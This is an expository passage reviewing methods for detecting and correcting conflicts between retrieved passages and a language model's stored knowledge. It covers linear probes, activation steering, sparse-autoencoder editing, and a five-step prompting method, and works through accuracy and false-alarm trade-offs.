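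Basu and colleagues found that a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught 45% of the hazards. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because AUROC and the share of hazards caught are different measures, and a better method of reading the answers raised the 45% to 73%. The probe could also have partly relied on differences between the sources of the cases. Most hazards were in cases written by a doctor, while most harmless examples were real messages, and a classifier that only told these two sources apart would have an AUROC of 0.83.

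Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model by editing its activations. The best method made the model catch 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Editing sparse autoencoder features had no effect. That isn't strong evidence against SpARE, because they trained their autoencoder on about 63,000 tokens and edited one layer. For SpARE, Zhao and colleagues trained theirs for Llama2-7B on 10 billion tokens and edited four layers.

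These failures are in how the model uses information in its own activations. A separate program can act on a probe's output instead, and Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe this way to flag cases for human review. On SelfAware, a program that withheld the answer whenever the probe classified a question as unanswerable would abstain on nearly all unanswerable questions, while the model alone abstains on a quarter. But for knowledge conflicts, a human reviewer would still have to find out which source was right.

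### Asking the model to compare the sources

Context-Driven Decomposition, the method in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, needs no access to activations. It uses a prompt with five steps. The model writes out the passage's answer, then its own answer, and then whether the two conflict. Next it identifies the claim responsible for any conflict and judges whether that claim violates established facts, and finally it answers the question. Unlike ProbeRAG, the method can reject a false passage.

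The five-step method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with altered passages from 63.0% to 78.1%, in a test of 2,250 questions that each had an original passage and an altered one. A single instruction to override the passage when it contradicted established facts raised accuracy to 73.5% on its own. The five steps did clearly better than this instruction on swapped names and logical contradictions, but not on altered dates or distracting text.

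With the original passages, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. They take about three times as much computation as an ordinary answer. If one passage in twenty were altered, using the steps on every prompt would reduce overall accuracy from about 84% to 68%. The steps would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages were altered.

It would therefore make sense to use the five steps only after an alarm. The researchers tried this by prompting Gemini to score the contradiction from 0 to 1 and sending cases that scored above 0.7 to the full procedure. This selected 30% of the altered cases and gave 68.5% accuracy on them, one point more than expected from choosing 30% at random.

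A good conflict probe should select prompts better, but false alarms would still matter. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, the 45 conflicts caught in 1,000 prompts would yield about 7 more correct answers, while the 95 false alarms would lose about 17. The higher threshold, which catches 30 conflicts and raises 10 false alarms, would give a net gain of about 3. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that flagged prompts respond like average ones. Outside developers also can't probe Gemini's activations.

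The method also improved three Claude models' accuracy on altered passages by 2.2 to 4.6 points. It is a practical option when developers can't read a model's activations.

### Several passages, long reasoning and new models

The linear probes on NQSwap give one score for a prompt with one passage, but search components often return several passages. If each of ten passages has an independent 5% chance of containing a conflict, about 40% of prompts will contain at least one. A single score wouldn't show which passage was responsible, and it could also reflect contradictions between the passages. ProbeRAG avoids this by scoring statements individually, but that creates more chances for error. Suppose the detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly passes 82% of agreeing statements, in line with its accuracy on SQuAD. If its errors are independent, about 86% of prompts with ten agreeing statements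 would trigger at least one false alarm.

Extra passages also make steering harder. With one false passage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its stored answer 56.8% of the time when steered with Lou and colleagues' method. With eight, it did so only 47.9% of the time, although the gain from steering was larger because the unsteered rate was much lower.

Long reasoning poses a different problem because a probe at the end of the prompt is applied before the reasoning begins. Tang and colleagues point out that once a reasoning step relies on a wrong premise, later steps may build consistently on it. Their models wrote between 520 and 870 tokens on average. A program could check every token and still raise an alarm before the final answer, but at their probe's false-alarm rate, a 700-token response would contain about 75 false flags. The program would have to wait for several flags close together or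 combine them over the whole response.

For every new model, developers have to repeat the closed-book test, relabel the passages, train new probes and choose a layer and threshold. These steps take little compute compared with training a sparse autoencoder for SpARE. Llama2-7B had no public autoencoders, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own, which took about 300 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each layer, or about 1,200 hours for the four layers they edited.
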